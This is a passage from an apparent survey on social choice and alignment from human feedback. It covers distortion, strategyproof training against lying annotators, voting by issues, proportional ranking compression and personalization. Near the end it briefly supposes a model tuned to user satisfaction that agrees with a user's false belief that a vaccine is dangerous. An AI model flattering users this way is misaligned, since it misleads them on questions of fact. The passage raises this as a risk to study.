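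Developers already divide requests between models, so this would be easy to carry out. It is less suitable for safety requirements that should not be averaged, because a stakeholder who objects to any chance of a dangerous answer will not accept sending even a small share of requests to a system that gives one.

### Asking people more than once

A developer can often learn more by recording which answers came from the same person. In the example with many responses, suppose each annotator compares A with two others. Annotators would choose A both times in about 25.6% of cases, compared with about 25.0% for any other response tested the same way. With enough data, the developer could detect this small difference and infer that A has a few strong supporters, which they couldn't learn from single comparisons.

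Using this information may mean giving up the popular condition that a voting rule should not pick an option that loses a majority vote to every other option. With a small change to the example, A narrowly loses to each of the others but still has by far the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that a rule can't improve on the bound for single comparisons if it never gives such a loser more than an equal share of the probability. This result applies to both Nash learning and standard training, no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

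Halpern and colleagues describe several results on richer feedback. If utilities depend on known features of the responses, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can achieve something similar. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. A developer could then maximize something other than average utility, such as the product of utilities.

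These methods still require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The theorems on distortion assume that η is the same for everyone, so an annotator who answers carelessly looks like one with weak preferences. Response times raise the same problem, since a quick answer may come from a fast reader rather than a strong preference. Jevons's objection still applies, although an assumption that is roughly right on average may be good enough for training a chatbot.

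### The cost of honest feedback

Annotators may lie as well as make mistakes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how an annotator can benefit from lying when a developer estimates each annotator's utility and maximizes the total. Suppose response A scores ½ for detail and ½ for accuracy, while B scores ¾ for detail and 0 for accuracy. Annotator 1 cares only about detail and annotator 2 only about accuracy. A wins because its total utility is 1 and B's is ¾. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike accuracy as much as annotator 2 likes it, their reports on accuracy cancel out and only detail counts. B then wins, and annotator 1 gets ¾ instead of ½.

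A single liar can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an annotator who strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. In the worst case, this makes the trained model almost worthless to the group.

Any training method that prevents all such lies, called a strategyproof method, can also end up with only 1/k of the best possible total utility, where k is the number of annotators. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the lottery version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A method that follows one annotator may do the opposite of what the others want, and everyone may dislike both options if the method can only choose between two fixed responses.

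As with budgets, a median can help when preferences have enough structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer, then take the median weight for each feature, allowing for errors in the estimates. This works only if a developer can change the average amount of one feature without changing any other, for example by making answers more polite without making them longer. If so, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as annotators judge more examples.

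With enough annotators and examples, total utility also approaches the maximum, but the proof relies on the median weight being close to the average. The two are far apart in the earlier Pell Grants example, where the minority cared much more than the majority and the median would leave the grants out.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers payments instead. In its model, several groups each report a reward model, and the developer trains one language model to maximize the total reward. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it likes some response, which makes the responses it prefers more likely. Payments like those of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can remove this incentive. Kleine Buening and colleagues reply that such payments are often impractical. Payments seem more realistic for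 companies sharing a model than for members of the public, whose influence would then depend on what they could pay.

### One decision at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make many decisions between two options, such as which of two patients gets a kidney. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. A model's *impact* is the average amount of each feature that its decisions deliver, compared with tossing a coin every time. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if they decide some cases differently. The possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two is also possible, and finding the impact with the highest total utility is a standard mathematical problem.

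Suppose Ann cares only about how many years of life a kidney adds, and Ben only about how long patients have waited. Two kinds of case are equally common:

- In case 1, patient P would gain two more years of life than patient Q but has waited one year less.
- In case 2, P would gain one more year of life than Q but has waited two years less.

Ann wants P to get the kidney in both cases, and Ben wants Q to get it. If a year of life counts the same for Ann and Ben, total utility is highest when P gets it in case 1 and Q in case 2. Ann and Ben then each win the case that matters more to them, and both do better than with a coin toss. But Ann could get P the kidney both times by claiming that years of life matter three times as much to her.

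*Voting by issues* removes this incentive by counting only which side people take in each case. Extra votes for an option can never lower its chance of winning, and an option that everyone votes for must win. A false vote can therefore only hurt the voter in that case, and it can't bring a gain in another because the rule decides each case separately. In effect, this applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's exception for two options to each case. But the rule takes no account of how much each case matters to people. If it treats Ann and Ben equally, and P and Q equally, it can only toss a coin in both cases, so Ann and Ben lose the trade they could have made.

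Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof and chooses the best impact when everyone has the same preferences. Other rules may also have both properties. The paper shows that any strategyproof rule must offer each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, as VCG does with its price list, and then choose that person's favourite item. An explicit description of all such rules remains an open problem.

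One way to vote by issues is to decide each case as a randomly drawn person would. A single model can reproduce the impact of this random dictatorship exactly, or as closely as the developer likes. Standard training can produce such a model if annotators make no mistakes, judge all kinds of case equally often, and see the same mix of cases that the model will face later. Annotators then have no reason to lie, because the model only reproduces their choices on average. In the earlier example they had a reason, because the developer pushed the model towards the response with the highest score.

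In the worst case, random dictatorship loses nearly all the possible utility, because a large majority with weak preferences can outweigh a minority with strong ones. To see whether this happens in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to different features in four existing datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley dilemmas and language-model responses. The loss from random dictatorship was limited in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered.

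The language-model data covered 2,387 annotators. Standard training, random dictatorship and the model with the highest total utility would each have left some of them worse off than random choices. Setting a minimum utility for everyone could prevent this by giving extra weight to anybody who would otherwise fall below it. Average utility fell as the minimum rose, mainly because protecting the preferences of a few annotators greatly reduced the utility of others.

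These figures come from calculations on past choices and assume that 15 features capture what the language-model annotators cared about. The approach also seems better suited to allocating kidneys than to writing text. A chatbot has countless possible responses to a prompt, and voting on them two at a time can produce a cycle.

### A small set of models

A developer can train several reward models for people with different views instead of reconciling everyone's preferences in one model. Halpern and colleagues list some ways to use them. A chatbot could show several answers together, combine them into a consensus statement, let users choose a perspective, or pick one of the models at random each time. Picking at random resembles random dictatorship, with a few models in place of the whole population. If the models instead vote on a single answer, they need a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem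 applies to them as it does to people.

The developer also has to decide which views to include. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask how a few rankings can fairly represent many. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, A, B, and we want to represent them with two rankings. Each ranking should then stand for half the voters. The researchers study three ways to make this precise:

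- *Positional proportionality*: if half the voters put an option in first place, or in the top two, at least one of the two rankings must do so too.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions*: if half the voters have the same set of options at the top, in any order, at least one ranking must have that set at the top.
- *Pairwise proportionality*: if half the voters prefer one option to another, at least one ranking must put it higher.

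Each condition also requires both rankings to follow the voters when all of them agree. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A meet all three conditions. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C meet only the condition for coalitions. For example, neither puts C above A, although half the voters do.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that we can always satisfy positional proportionality, and always satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions. But whenever there are at least two representative rankings and at least two more voters than rankings, some voter preferences make pairwise proportionality impossible. With two rankings and an even number of voters, this can happen because both rankings must follow every unanimous preference but order every tied pair in opposite ways. As with majority cycles, the problem disappears if preferences are single-peaked.

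This impossibility may matter less than it seems, because pairwise proportionality isn't always a good test of representation. For Condorcet's three voters, the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A satisfy it because each majority preference appears in one of them, even though no voter holds the second ranking. The results also assume that people rank all the options, but annotators often compare only a few pairs.

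### A different answer for each person

If half the users value only response A and the other half only response B, using the same lottery between A and B for everyone gives users an average of half their maximum utility. Personalization doubles that by giving each user their favourite. Arrow's conditions don't apply, because the developer no longer needs a group ranking.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that chatbot accounts already hold useful information, such as custom instructions, settings and memories of earlier conversations. They use this kind of information to sort users into groups, which can overlap. A nurse in Texas belongs with both nurses and Texans, but the model can't follow a separate policy for each group when it answers her. Training separately for every combination of 20 groups could require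 more than a million versions of the model.

The method keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to, and learns from one comparison per user. With enough data, it guarantees a distortion bound for every group at once, whereas Nash learning achieves the same bound only for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, that group's distortion can fall close to 1. But if a developer's information about users is unrelated to their preferences, personalization can't improve on the bound.

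Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so the group got roughly 93% of what its best single lottery could have provided, instead of 78%. Coffee is an easy case because what one person drinks doesn't harm anyone else.

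A model that serves individuals well may still misrepresent a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims that developers often confuse: covering the range of views people hold, following a particular perspective on request, and giving each view as often as people hold it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group support a policy. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall 50–50 split but misrepresents both groups. A model told to answer as a member of a group may also rely on stereotypes rather than its members' actual views.

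Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization could narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. They report that some researchers therefore want to limit it. This worry is strongest for questions of fact. A user who believes that a vaccine is dangerous may prefer answers that agree, and a model that maximizes this user's reported satisfaction would provide them. Personalizing the tone or length of an answer carries much less of this risk.

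Personalization also doesn't help when one decision affects several people. A hospital can't give the same kidney to both Ann's preferred patient and Ben's. Even a private answer can affect others, such as when one person asks for help deceiving another. In these cases the developer still has to decide whose preferences count and how much, and the limits on voting rules apply again.
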